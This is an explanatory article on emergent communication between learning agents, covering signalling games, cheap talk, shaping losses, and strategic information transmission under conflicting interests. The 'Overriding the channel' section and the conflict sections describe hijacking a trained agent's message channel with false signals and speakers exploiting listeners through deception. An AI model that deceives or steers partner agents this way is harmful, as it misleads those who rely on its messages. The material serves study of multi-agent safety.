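# Emergent communication between AI agents and its exploitation when interests diverge

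## What is emergent communication, and what do cooperating agents gain from it?

Emergent communication is a signalling system that artificial agents learn through training, with no meanings fixed in advance. At first, the symbols one agent sends mean nothing to the other. They acquire meaning because training reinforces the ways of sending and reading them that earn more reward. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, date the deep-learning work on the subject to 2016 and 2017, but the philosopher David Lewis described the game at its core in 1969. Their definition excludes systems that simply result from training on human language, so two chatbots conversing in English do not count, although they have some of the same problems.

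Engineers are interested in learned codes because teams of robots or vehicles often need to share what each member sees. Most experiments have trained the agents on a common goal. Much less is known about what happens to an agent that relies on such a code when a partner has a different goal.

### Several learners, each with a partial view

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does, to increase the total reward. The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, probabilities for the next state that depend on the agents' combined actions, and a reward function for each agent. *When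 Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) classifies variants of this model by what each agent can observe and how the agents' rewards relate, both of which matter for communication.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) argues that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees only part of the state. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) reports an experiment that supports this. It simulated cars crossing a junction, each of which could see only the cells around it but could send signals to all the others. Communication helped more as the field of view shrank. With communication, even cars that could see nothing avoided collisions in 90% of runs.

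How the agents' rewards are related determines whether they have reason to tell each other the truth. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, rewards are "neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed" (*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, 2025). Negotiation is a typical mixed-motive game. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version in which two agents value the same objects differently and talk before they trade.

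### A code with two signals

In one version of Lewis's signalling game, a prize is behind the left or right door with equal probability. The speaker sees where it is and shows the listener a red or blue card. The listener sees only the card and opens one door. Both receive 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it is not.

The speaker and the listener each have four possible rules. The table gives the share of rounds in which each pair of rules leads to the prize.

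| Speaker's rule | Red: open left; blue: open right | Red: open right; blue: open left | Always open left | Always open right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for left, blue for right | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Blue for left, red for right | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always red | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always blue | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two of the sixteen pairs always succeed, two always fail, and the other twelve succeed half the time, which is also the average for players who pick their rules at random. Lewis called the two successful pairs signalling systems. Nothing about the colours favours one system over the other, so Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, describes the meaning of the signals as purely conventional. It depends on which of the two systems the players happen to settle into.

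The agents may also settle on no code at all. A speaker might always show red while the listener always opens the left door. The speaker gains nothing by changing the cards, since the listener ignores them, and the listener gains nothing by attending to cards that never vary. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, which Sobel (2007) defines in *Signaling Games* as one where the speaker's strategy does not depend on what the speaker knows and the listener's does not depend on the signal. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that games of this type always have such an equilibrium. When the two sides have the same interests, these games also have an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything, but shared interests don't guarantee that the agents will reach it.

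Learners do not always find the code. Skyrms reviews results for the replicator dynamics, a simple model in which rules that do better than average spread through a population. The model is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to one of the two signalling systems. When one state is more likely than the other, some populations stay with babbling. If the prize is behind the left door nine times in ten, for example, a listener who always opens that door already succeeds 90% of the time, so a perfect code can add only 10 percentage points. With three states, some populations get stuck on a partial code that uses one signal for two of the states. Deep-learning researchers meet the same difficulty on a larger scale, and often add shaping, an extra reward or loss that steers agents towards using the channel.

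### Cheap talk

The cards in this game are an example of cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, characterised as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable" communication. The cards are costless because the payoff depends on the prize and the door, whatever card the speaker shows. They are nonbinding because showing one does not commit the speaker to anything afterwards, and nonverifiable because the listener cannot check the card against the prize before choosing. Foerster and colleagues built a similar channel, in which other agents observe a message but it has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. Recent work on language models, such as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), also uses this definition.

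A channel of this kind offers no protection against lies, but cooperating agents don't need any, because a speaker who misleads the listener loses as much as the listener does. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that communication can only raise payoffs when the agents' incentives coincide.

Free signals also make it easier for a code to get started. Skyrms describes a variant in which one state has probability one third, sending one of the two signals lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3, and listening lowers the receiver's by 0.1. Babbling, where the sender always sends the free signal and the receiver ignores it, is then self-enforcing because either player who departs from it alone does strictly worse. Without these reductions, a player can depart from babbling without losing anything, so the two can drift towards a code.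 This case for free, unchecked messages depends on the players sharing a payoff, and it weakens as their interests diverge.

### One network or several agents

Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of training a communication channel, and the difference between them affects what we can infer from a learned code about agents with their own goals.

Reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL, is the more direct method. Each agent has a neural network that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring, and RIAL treats sending a message as one more action. The speaker learns whether a message helped only from the reward that follows. This makes learning slow, because a useful message brings a reward only if the listener already interprets it correctly. If the listener misreads it, training discourages the speaker from sending it again.

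Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) removes much of the guesswork by connecting the output of the speaker's network directly to the input of the listener's during training, when messages are real numbers instead of symbols. If the listener mispredicts future reward, the algorithm computes how a small change in the message would have changed the error. It passes this gradient back through the channel to adjust the speaker's weights. After training, the agents run separately and the system rounds each message to 0 or 1.

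A toy problem in the same paper shows this advantage. Two agents each see a random bit, the listener chooses between two actions, and the reward is +1 or −1, depending on the combination of both bits and the action. Until the agents share a code, the average reward is zero whatever message the speaker sends, so a RIAL speaker has nothing to learn from. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the listener saw and did, so its updates do not cancel out.

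The larger experiments gave similar results. One used a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only through a light switch there. They go free if one of them correctly announces that all have visited. With three prisoners, every method found an optimal strategy within 5,000 rounds, but with four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents with no communication channel. In another task, each agent had to guess a handwritten digit that only the other could see, and the two could exchange one bit per step. DIAL reached optimal performance, while RIAL did not learn at all.

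CommNet, by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, takes DIAL's approach further. Each agent receives the average of the other agents' internal states as a vector, and gradients flow through the whole system. In the simplest test, five agents drawn at random from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only their own identities. Agents trained by reinforcement learning pulled 94% of the possible distinct levers with the communication channel and 59% without it. The gap slightly overstates the channel's benefit, because agents pulling levers at random would average 67%.

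Because every agent in this design receives the same reward, Sukhbaatar and colleagues see "no difference" between a set of separate controllers and one larger model that controls all the agents. Lazaridou and Baroni take the same view of DIAL. They argue that a continuous channel is in effect one more layer inside a single large network, and that a simulation is genuinely multi-agent only if the channel is discrete, which lets no gradients through. The gradient changes the speaker's messages to reduce the listener's errors. This makes sense only if the listener's success is also the speaker's, and it requires access to the listener's internal workings. An independent partner would provide neither the shared success nor the access. RIAL is closer to communication between separate parties, although one version gives every agent a copy of the same network, and the version without such copies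 failed in the riddle with four prisoners.

### What a channel is worth, and to whom

Later work has obtained strong results from fully independent learners, which share no weights and pass no gradients to each other. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, placed two such agents on a five-by-five grid. Each agent sees only the three-by-three block around itself, and neither can see the other. The grid holds two items with different scores, and each agent learns the score of only one. At every step, each agent can send one of four symbols. They succeed if both pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment, within ten steps. The shared reward is +1 plus a bonus for speed if they succeed, and −1 if they fail.

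To measure how much the messages helped, the researchers used only rounds in which both items had high scores, since an agent that sees an extreme score can often guess the answer alone. Agents with the channel succeeded in 85% of these rounds, compared with 40% for agents trained without it. Agents that had no channel but could see each other move succeeded in 60%, so watching a partner can partly replace messages. A simple classifier recovered the items' scores and positions from the messages at better than chance, which shows that the messages carried relevant information.

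The same experiments also show that a code can be specific to the partners who developed it. On ordinary test rounds, two agents trained only with each other succeeded 98.7% of the time. When the researchers paired an agent with an exact copy of itself, success fell to 6.5%, because each agent had learned to send signals in one code and read them in another. When agents trained in groups of three, success with a copy rose to 94.4%. Training with more than one partner thus made the code more widely usable, although all the partners wanted the same item.

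Lazaridou and Baroni consider it a serious weakness of the field that most simulations test agents with the same partners they trained with. They want to know whether the agents learn any general skill in communicating. For safety, the partners' goals matter too. The structure of a signalling game doesn't make those goals agree. Rita and colleagues define separate rewards for the sender and the receiver, and *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* also allows the two payoffs to differ, so the experimenter makes the goals agree by setting the payoffs equal.

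Suppose the two players in the door game have learned that red means left and blue means right, and a new speaker takes over who earns 1 whenever the listener opens the wrong door. The new speaker only has to swap the cards, and the payoff in the table for a listener who keeps following the code drops from 1 to 0, below the ½ it could get by ignoring the cards. The listener had no reason to learn to guard against this during training, because every speaker it met gained from its success. A code learned among partners with the same goal includes no way to test whether a new partner shares that goal. The safety question is how much an agent that relies on the code can lose when a partner does not share it.

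## Why do agents ignore a channel, and how does shaping make them use it?

Agents that would both gain from a code may still settle on babbling, because each has a reason to use the channel only if the other already does. To address this, *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) adds two losses, which are quantities that training tries to reduce. One makes the speaker's messages vary with what it has seen, and the other makes the listener's actions vary with the messages it receives. The listener's loss matters for safety because it trains an agent to act on messages before they mean anything. Later researchers have used this method, compared their own methods with it and partly replaced it.

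### The joint exploration problem

Neither agent can discover the value of a channel by changing only its own behaviour. This is the joint exploration problem, and Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, derive it from each side in turn. A listener that receives message m and takes action a can expect the payoff

E[U(a | m)] = Σ P(z | m) U(a | z),

where the sum runs over the possible hidden states z, P(z | m) is the probability of a state given the message, and U(a | z) is the payoff of the action in that state. An untrained speaker picks its messages at random. Receiving m then leaves the probability of every state where it was, so P(z | m) equals P(z) and the message drops out of the formula. In the door game, each door wins half the time after a red card and half the time after a blue one.

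For a speaker that sees state z and sends m, the expected payoff is

E[U(m | z)] = Σ π(a | m) U(a | z),

where the sum now runs over the listener's actions and π(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after message m. An untrained listener takes every action equally often, whatever it receives. Every message therefore earns the same average payoff, as in the two-bit problem that gave RIAL nothing to learn from.

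For two states and two signals, X and Y, *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* gives the part of the reward due to communication as (p₁ − p₂)(q_X − q_Y). The first bracket measures how differently the speaker signals in the two states, and the second measures how differently the listener responds to the two signals. If both brackets are zero, changing only one leaves the product at zero.

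Eccles and colleagues point out that a slight pattern in the messages, arising by chance during training, fails to break the deadlock when a listener without messages has a single best action. Suppose the prize is behind the left door nine times in ten, and the speaker has started to show the matching card 80% of the time. After a blue card, which should mean "right", the prize is still behind the left door with probability 0.69. The listener does best to keep opening the left door, so the speaker's progress brings no extra reward. The listener gains from following the blue card only once the speaker's accuracy exceeds 90%.

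Cope and McBurney prove a similar threshold for speakers that must give up other work to send a signal. Suppose that work earns the team u, a correct guess by the listener earns 1, and there are N equally likely states. A team whose speaker never signals earns α = u + 1/N. A team whose speaker sometimes signals earns more only if the listener's guesses after a signal are correct with probability greater than α. With ten states and u = 0.4, accuracy would have to jump from 10% to more than 50% before signalling raised the team's earnings, so the team cannot develop a code through small improvements.

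Many training algorithms add to the difficulty by giving agents a small bonus for entropy, so that they keep trying new actions. Entropy measures how evenly an agent's choices are spread over its options. It is zero if the agent always chooses the same option and highest if all are equally likely. When applied to messages, the bonus pushes the speaker towards random signalling, which the listener is right to ignore.

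Exploration does some harm even when the listener needs no training. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) analyses a speaker that learns by trial and error and a listener that always knows the speaker's current policy and responds optimally. When the two share the same interests, the speaker learns to send informative messages even if its first policy is completely uninformative. In the baseline model, any stable outcome achieves at least 98% of the gain from full disclosure. But the listener responds cautiously because it knows that any message might be one of the speaker's random experiments. The speaker learns to exaggerate to compensate, and ends up using the same message for several states at the extremes of the range.

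In that model, the listener does not have to learn, and its action is a number that it can shift slightly, so even a weakly informative message changes what it does. The door game has neither advantage, because both agents have to learn and they choose among a few discrete actions.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* concludes that a training run which ends in babbling has not malfunctioned. The remedy is to push the agents towards a different equilibrium, which shaping can do, rather than to enlarge the channel.

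### Signalling and listening can come apart

The two losses build on a distinction from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019). An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or its actions. It shows positive listening if at least one message makes it behave differently than an empty message would. Lowe and colleagues call these definitions very loose, since most agents with a channel will satisfy them to some extent, and treat both as matters of degree.

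Their main experiment shows why one property does not imply the other. Two agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action, with new random payoffs every round. The messages predicted the senders' own next actions, which looked like communication. The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that nothing an agent sent could affect its partner. The messages agents sent still predicted their own actions about as well. With two actions per agent, the statistical dependence was 0.198 with scrambling and 0.202 without it. The pattern arose because each agent computed its action and its message from the same internal layers. When the researchers used separate networks, the dependence fell to 0.028.

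To detect listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC). It is the mutual information between the speaker's message and the listener's next action, or how much knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the action. The experimenter holds the listener's situation fixed, substitutes each possible message and records how the probabilities of the listener's next action change. Suppose the speaker in the door game shows red and blue cards equally often. A listener that always opens the left door after red and the right door after blue has a CIC of one bit. Its CIC falls to 0.19 bits if it follows the cards only three times in four, and to zero if it ignores them.

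Lowe and colleagues used CIC to examine agents after training. Jaques and colleagues, who devised a version of it at the same time, used it to reward speakers for their influence. Eccles and colleagues made it an objective for the listener.

### The speaker's loss

The loss for positive signalling starts from the mutual information between a message m and the speaker's trajectory x, meaning everything the agent has observed, done and received so far:

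I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x).

H(m) is the entropy of the speaker's messages across all situations. H(m | x) is the entropy that remains once the situation is known. The difference is largest when the speaker uses all its symbols equally often overall but always sends the same symbol in the same situation. In the door game, a speaker that shows red for left and blue for right reaches the maximum. One that always shows red scores zero because H(m) is zero, and one that picks its card by tossing a coin scores zero because the two terms are equal.

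Eccles and colleagues first tried to maximise this quantity directly and got poor results. They suggest this is because the speaker's choice in each situation is certain at the maximum, where the slope of the entropy is infinite. For a choice between two symbols, one of which has probability p, the slope is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Gradient-based training needs finite slopes to make steps of a sensible size.

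The other reason is that a speaker may need to switch codes. Suppose it has come to show red for left, while its listener is starting to read the cards the other way round. To change gradually from red to blue, the speaker must pass through a point where both cards are equally likely and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. A loss that pushes entropy towards zero in every situation blocks this change, so the speaker may be stuck with the first code it learns.

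The loss they settled on therefore aims at a moderate amount of randomness:

signalling loss = −λ H(m) + (H(m | x) − T)²,

averaged over situations. Training can lower it by spreading the symbols more evenly overall, which increases H(m), or by bringing the randomness within each situation closer to the target T. The weight λ sets the balance between the two aims. Eccles and colleagues typically set T at about half the highest possible entropy and found that the exact value made little difference. They used 1.0 in an experiment with 20 symbols and 0.8 in one with five. Both values lie above 0.69, so the speaker can move from one preferred symbol to another without straying from the target. At 0.8, its choice in each situation is still slightly more random than an even choice between two symbols.

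### The listener's loss

CIC in its original form covers one message and the next action. Eccles and colleagues extended it to all the messages a listener has received so far:

CIC = H(a | x′) − H(a | x).

Here x is the listener's trajectory and x′ is the same trajectory with every message removed. The formula measures how much the whole history of messages reduces uncertainty about the listener's next action a. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, defines the measure for several time steps the same way.

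It is hard to determine how the listener would act without the messages. To estimate this, the algorithm runs the listener's network a second time on the same observations and actions, with zeros in place of the messages. An additional training term adjusts this run's output to predict the listener's actual policy. Because this run has no access to the messages, its best prediction is the listener's average behaviour over the messages the listener might have received. The distance between the two policies then measures how much the messages affect the listener's behaviour.

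Information theory has a standard measure for that distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but training was more stable with the simpler L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences:

listening loss = −Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|.

The sum runs over the listener's actions, π is its policy with the messages, and π̄ is its policy without them. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by increasing the distance between the two policies. In the door game, a listener without cards opens each door half the time. If it always opens the left door when it sees a red card, the distance is |1 − ½| + |0 − ½| = 1. If it ignores the cards, the distance is 0.

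This loss rewards the listener for responding to messages, whether or not the response helps. A listener that opens the right door after red and the left door after blue also reaches a distance of 1, even though it would lose every round with a speaker who uses the opposite code. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that "most ways of conditioning actions on messages are actively unhelpful to the task", particularly while the speaker has no good code. The speaker's loss has a milder form of the same problem, because much of what an agent observes is irrelevant to the task, and a speaker can satisfy the loss by reporting it. Eccles and colleagues intended both losses only to get agents to use the channel, after which the task reward should favour codes that help.

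They also tested a version of the listening loss that removes only the latest message from the comparison, but it brought no improvement. A likely reason is that a listener with a memory learns little from one more copy of a symbol it has already received many times.

### Two experiments

The first task was to add two digits. The speaker and listener each saw a separate image of a handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, the listener named one of the 19 possible sums, and both received a reward of 1 if the sum was correct and 0 otherwise. A listener that ignores the channel sees only its own digit, so it can be right only one time in ten. Eccles and colleagues counted a run as good if its average reward ended above 0.2.

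The other task, Treasure Hunt, lasted 500 steps per round. Four vertical tunnels lead down from a horizontal tunnel at the top of a grid and stop just short of another at the bottom. A treasure lies at the foot of one vertical tunnel. The agent in the bottom tunnel, the finder, can see the treasure when passing beneath it but cannot reach it. The agent at the top, the collector, can reach it but, without help, would have to search the tunnels one by one. At every step each agent can send one of five symbols. Both receive a reward of 1 when the collector reaches the treasure, which then reappears at the foot of a randomly chosen tunnel. A run counted as good if its final reward exceeded 13, the best that any of 50 runs without a channel had achieved.

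The table shows the results of 50 runs for each combination of losses.

| Extra losses | Digits: good runs (95% interval) | Digits: reward in good runs | Treasure Hunt: good runs (95% interval) | Treasure Hunt: reward in good runs | Treasure Hunt: reward in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% (0–7%) | – | 28% (18–42%) | 14.67 | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% (76–94%) | 0.92 | 64% (50–76%) | 14.95 | 13.94 |
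| Signalling | 98% (90–100%) | 0.99 | 84% (71–92%) | 14.69 | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% (93–100%) | 0.98 | 94% (84–98%) | 15.41 | 15.14 |

In the digit task, the researchers also checked whether the losses worked for the reason they had proposed. At intervals during training, they calculated how much reward the best possible listener could gain from the current speaker's messages, and how much the best possible speaker could gain from the current listener's responses. Without shaping, both figures stayed low. With the listening loss, the speaker's possible gain rose before the listener's, while with the signalling loss the listener's rose first. Each loss gives the other agent something to learn from, as the theory of the joint exploration problem predicts.

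Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener produced no good runs in the digit task and no significant improvement in Treasure Hunt. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that no message has any influence when the listener ignores them all, so the speaker remains indifferent between messages.

The losses did more to start communication than to improve it. In Treasure Hunt, the two losses together raised the average reward by 22% over all runs, but by only 5% among runs where communication emerged. Many agents learned only partial codes. In one typical solution, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel and left the collector to search the others.

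The conference that accepted the paper published its reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), which raise doubts about how far these results extend. One reviewer thought the unshaped agents were "a bit too outmatched" and suspected that other training techniques might have helped them. Eccles and colleagues had tried entropy bonuses from 0 to 0.3 for those agents' actions and messages in the digit task, but none did better than silence, so removing the pressure towards random messages was not enough by itself. They did not test a curriculum that starts with easier problems, which the same reviewer suggested. Another reviewer asked for harder tasks, larger vocabularies and teams of more than two. The reviews also include doubts about the idea behind the listening loss, since an agent may react to a message it hasn't understood, or understand one that gives it no reason to change its behaviour.

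### Overriding the channel

To test whether the collector acted on the finder's symbols, Eccles and colleagues took over the channel. They chose two pairs of agents trained with both losses, one with the median final reward and one with the highest. Training had ended, so the collectors could no longer adapt.

In the median pair, when the finder sent one particular symbol, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. The highest-scoring pair used several symbols less consistently. When its finder sent the clearest of them, the treasure was in the leftmost tunnel 56% of the time. After 100 steps of normal play, the researchers replaced all the finder's messages with the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. They sent it regardless of where the treasure was, so it was usually false. Then they measured how long the collector took to come within three squares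 of the foot of that tunnel, where the treasure would still be just out of view.

| Pair | Normal messages | Constant message |
|---|---|---|
| Median reward | 100.6 steps | 36.1 steps |
| Highest reward | 85.4 steps | 41.3 steps |

These figures are averages over 100 rounds. Eccles and colleagues ran the test to show that the agents understood each other, and it shows that the symbols directed the collector's movements. It also shows that whoever controls the channel can send the collector almost to the end of a tunnel of their choice before it can see whether anything is there.

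The researchers did not report how much reward the collector lost, or whether it kept following the symbol after finding an empty tunnel. They also did not override the channel for agents that had learned to communicate without the extra losses, as 28% of the unshaped pairs in Treasure Hunt did. So the result shows that trained listeners rely on the channel, but not that shaping made them rely on it more. Eccles and colleagues mention in their conclusion that both habits could make an agent easier to exploit when interests diverge, but the agents in all their experiments shared one reward.

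### Later uses and replacements

Much of the later work uses positive signalling and positive listening to measure communication, and trains the agents by other means. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trained teams whose members all use copies of the same network, with extra connections that carry gradients around the step where messages become discrete. They used the two concepts only to analyse the result. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses them only for analysis, with agents that hunt prey on a grid. In one example, an agent broadcasts a message after finding the prey, and a partner that is blind by design turns round on the next step and heads towards it. The paper measures listening by the reward the team gains when the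 channel is switched on.

Other researchers have changed how the speaker is trained. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) adapts the signalling loss to messages made of real numbers instead of discrete symbols. An alternative to the signalling loss is to train the speaker as an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, and to send the compressed version as the message. According to *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023), autoencoded messages outperform the signalling loss when the symbols are discrete. That paper's own method uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones. The paper compares this method with others, including the listening loss. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) also uses contrastive learning to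 align agents' messages, and *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the learning of messages from the reward.

An autoencoder ties a message to what the speaker has observed, whereas the signalling loss only requires messages to differ between situations. The signalling loss also doesn't directly train the listener to respond, so unless the designer adds a listening loss, the listener has to learn from the task whether the messages are worth acting on.

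Cope and McBurney start instead with signals that already mean something. Their listener sometimes receives a message from the speaker and sometimes an informative signal from an outside source, and it cannot tell which is which. The outside signals give it a reason to respond, and the speaker can then get the same response by imitating them. In simulations of agents that gather resources, this helped both evolutionary methods and reinforcement learning. Biologists know mimicry mainly as a form of deception, as when certain spiders lure male moths by imitating the scent of females. Cope and McBurney's agents share a goal, so their mimicry does no harm, but it too works because the receiver responds to the signal without being able to identify the sender.

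Researchers now train language models with similar loss and reward terms. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models playing crewmates must identify an imposter in their group through discussion. A listening loss trains each model to predict who the imposter is, and a speaking reward depends on how each message changes the other crewmates' belief in the correct answer. Unlike the losses of Eccles and colleagues, these terms distinguish helpful responses from harmful ones, but they require a trainer who knows the correct answer.

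## Can honest communication survive a conflict of interest?

A listener that ignores messages from an agent with the same goal gives up reward that both could have had, but ignoring them may be its best choice when their goals differ. Some honest communication can survive when the agents' interests only partly conflict. Economists worked out how much in the 1980s, and experiments with learning agents have since complicated their answer.

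### A speaker with a bias

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who knows the state of the world and a listener whose action determines both players' payoffs. They looked for equilibria, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In every equilibrium they found, the speaker divides the range of possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state.

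The usual example can be put in terms of a budget. A project needs an amount x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker knows x, and the listener sets the budget y. Their payoffs are

listener: −(y − x)²

speaker: −(y − x − b)²

The listener wants the budget to match the need, while the speaker wants it to be higher by b, the bias.

Honest reporting of exact figures cannot last in this situation. If the listener believed the reports, the speaker would add b to every one. The listener would learn to subtract b, the speaker would add more, and so on. Vague reports, which give only an interval, can remain honest because the smallest possible exaggeration is to name the next interval up, and that may raise the budget more than the speaker wants.

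A listener who knows only that x lies in a certain interval does best to choose the midpoint. When x falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the speaker must be indifferent between the two messages, so the speaker's preferred budget (the boundary plus b) must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This implies that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

With a bias of 0.05, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals have lengths w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, which add up to 1 if w is about 0.133. The boundaries are therefore at about 0.133 and 0.467, and the listener sets a budget of 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. Four intervals won't fit, because the increases alone would add up to 1.2. If the project needs 0.12, the speaker would like a budget of 0.17. The honest message brings 0.067, which is 0.103 below that, and the exaggerated one brings 0.3, which is 0.13 above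 it, so the speaker tells the truth.

The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The last column compares the listener's average squared error with that of a listener who always sets the budget at 0.5.

| Bias | Intervals | Boundaries | Reduction in the listener's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
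| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

An equilibrium with two intervals requires a bias below 0.25. At or above that level, the only equilibrium is babbling, and the listener is right to ignore whatever the speaker sends. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that interval equilibria exist, but they supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

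The speaker also loses from the listener's distrust. At a bias of 0.05, its average loss in the three-interval equilibrium is about 0.018. If it could bind itself to report x exactly, its loss would be b², or 0.0025. Cheap talk, by definition, excludes such a binding commitment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats one party's advance commitment to an information policy as a separate problem, called information design or Bayesian persuasion.

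### Equilibria that learners do not reach

Crawford and Sobel's intervals describe codes that would last if both players already used them, but learning agents may never arrive at such a code. They may get stuck in babbling, as they sometimes do even when their interests agree, or fail to settle on any equilibrium.

In the model by Calvano and colleagues, where the listener always knows the learning speaker's current policy, a speaker that shares the listener's interests becomes informative. For a biased speaker in the budget problem, Calvano and colleagues prove that if the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states and the speaker explores only a little, its policy can settle only near an equilibrium but has zero probability of settling on any of them. The policy therefore keeps changing indefinitely.

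In their simulations, with 21 possible states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the speaker sends the same message for all the highest states. For lower states, it keeps inflating its reports. It learns to send the message that used to mean a slightly higher state, the listener revises its reading of that message, and the speaker moves up again. Eventually the speaker hardly ever sends the message that once stood for the lowest state. The listener then treats that message as uninformative and responds with a budget near the middle. That budget suits the speaker in the middle states, so it starts sending the message there, and the cycle continues.

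In these simulations, both players earned more on average than in the best equilibrium Crawford and Sobel's theory allows. The speaker never kept to a fixed code, and in that sense it was not honest, but a listener that knew the current code could always learn something from its messages.

That condition is hard to meet. Calvano and colleagues expect communication to be less informative if the listener adapts more slowly than the speaker, and they suggest it might collapse into babbling. In the extreme case, the listener's policy is frozen after training, so it would keep interpreting messages by a code the speaker had already abandoned.

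Information can flow outside equilibrium even when interests are completely opposed. In any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the listener gains nothing from the channel. The speaker can always send the same message, so the listener earns no more than it could uninformed, and the listener can secure that amount by ignoring every message. But *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Elliott Wagner (2012) that players whose behaviour never converges can sustain partial information transfer in such a game.

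The door game shows how signals can be fully informative without helping the listener. Suppose the speaker wants the listener to open the wrong door, and the two take turns adjusting. The listener learns that red means left, so the speaker swaps the cards. The listener learns the new code, and the speaker swaps them back. Anyone who knew the current code could always identify the right door from the cards, but the listener wins in only half of the periods. Its average is ½, the same as if it had ignored the cards.

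Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, measured how often communication of any kind evolves. They generated 1,500 random games at each of ten levels of common interest, defined by how closely the two players agree on the ranking of the listener's actions in each state. Every game had three states, three signals and three actions. They started each game from 1,000 random mixes of strategies and let the more successful strategies spread. The share of runs that ended with informative signals rose steadily with common interest.

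At the lowest level, where the two players rank the actions in opposite orders, about 10,000 runs still ended with informative signals. Most of these runs were in lasting cycles. In one, the listener's actions kept carrying between 0.67 and 0.69 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith explain these cycles mainly as alternating exploitation, as in the door game. They also found some cooperation, which is possible because opposite rankings do not make a game zero-sum. In the cycle above, one signal always ruled out one of the three states, and the listener could rely on that.

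None of these runs was approaching an informative equilibrium. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added mutation, a small amount of random change in strategies, every case of communication at the lowest level of common interest disappeared. Exploration has a similar effect in reinforcement learning, so communication under complete opposition may be too fragile to matter much for trained agents.

### Conflict on a circle

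Noukhovitch and colleagues tested neural networks at different levels of conflict. In their game, the speaker sees a target angle on a circle and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of at least 64. The listener answers with an angle. The listener's target lies b degrees further around the circle, and the listener sees neither target. Each agent's loss is the angle between the listener's answer and that agent's target.

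At a bias of 0 degrees, the targets coincide and the game is fully cooperative. At 180 degrees, the targets are on opposite sides of the circle and the two losses always add up to 180, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. If the messages carry no information, the answer misses each target by 90 degrees on average. An average loss below 90 for either agent is evidence that the messages carried information, because the agents have no other way to influence each other.

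The researchers trained the speaker with ordinary reinforcement learning and gave it no reward for signalling or influence. DIAL passes the listener's gradients back to the speaker, but they rejected this because it would let the speaker train through its opponent's policy, which they considered an unfair advantage between competitors. They tried 100 combinations of training settings for each of seven biases, spaced 30 degrees apart, and kept the combination with the lowest total loss.

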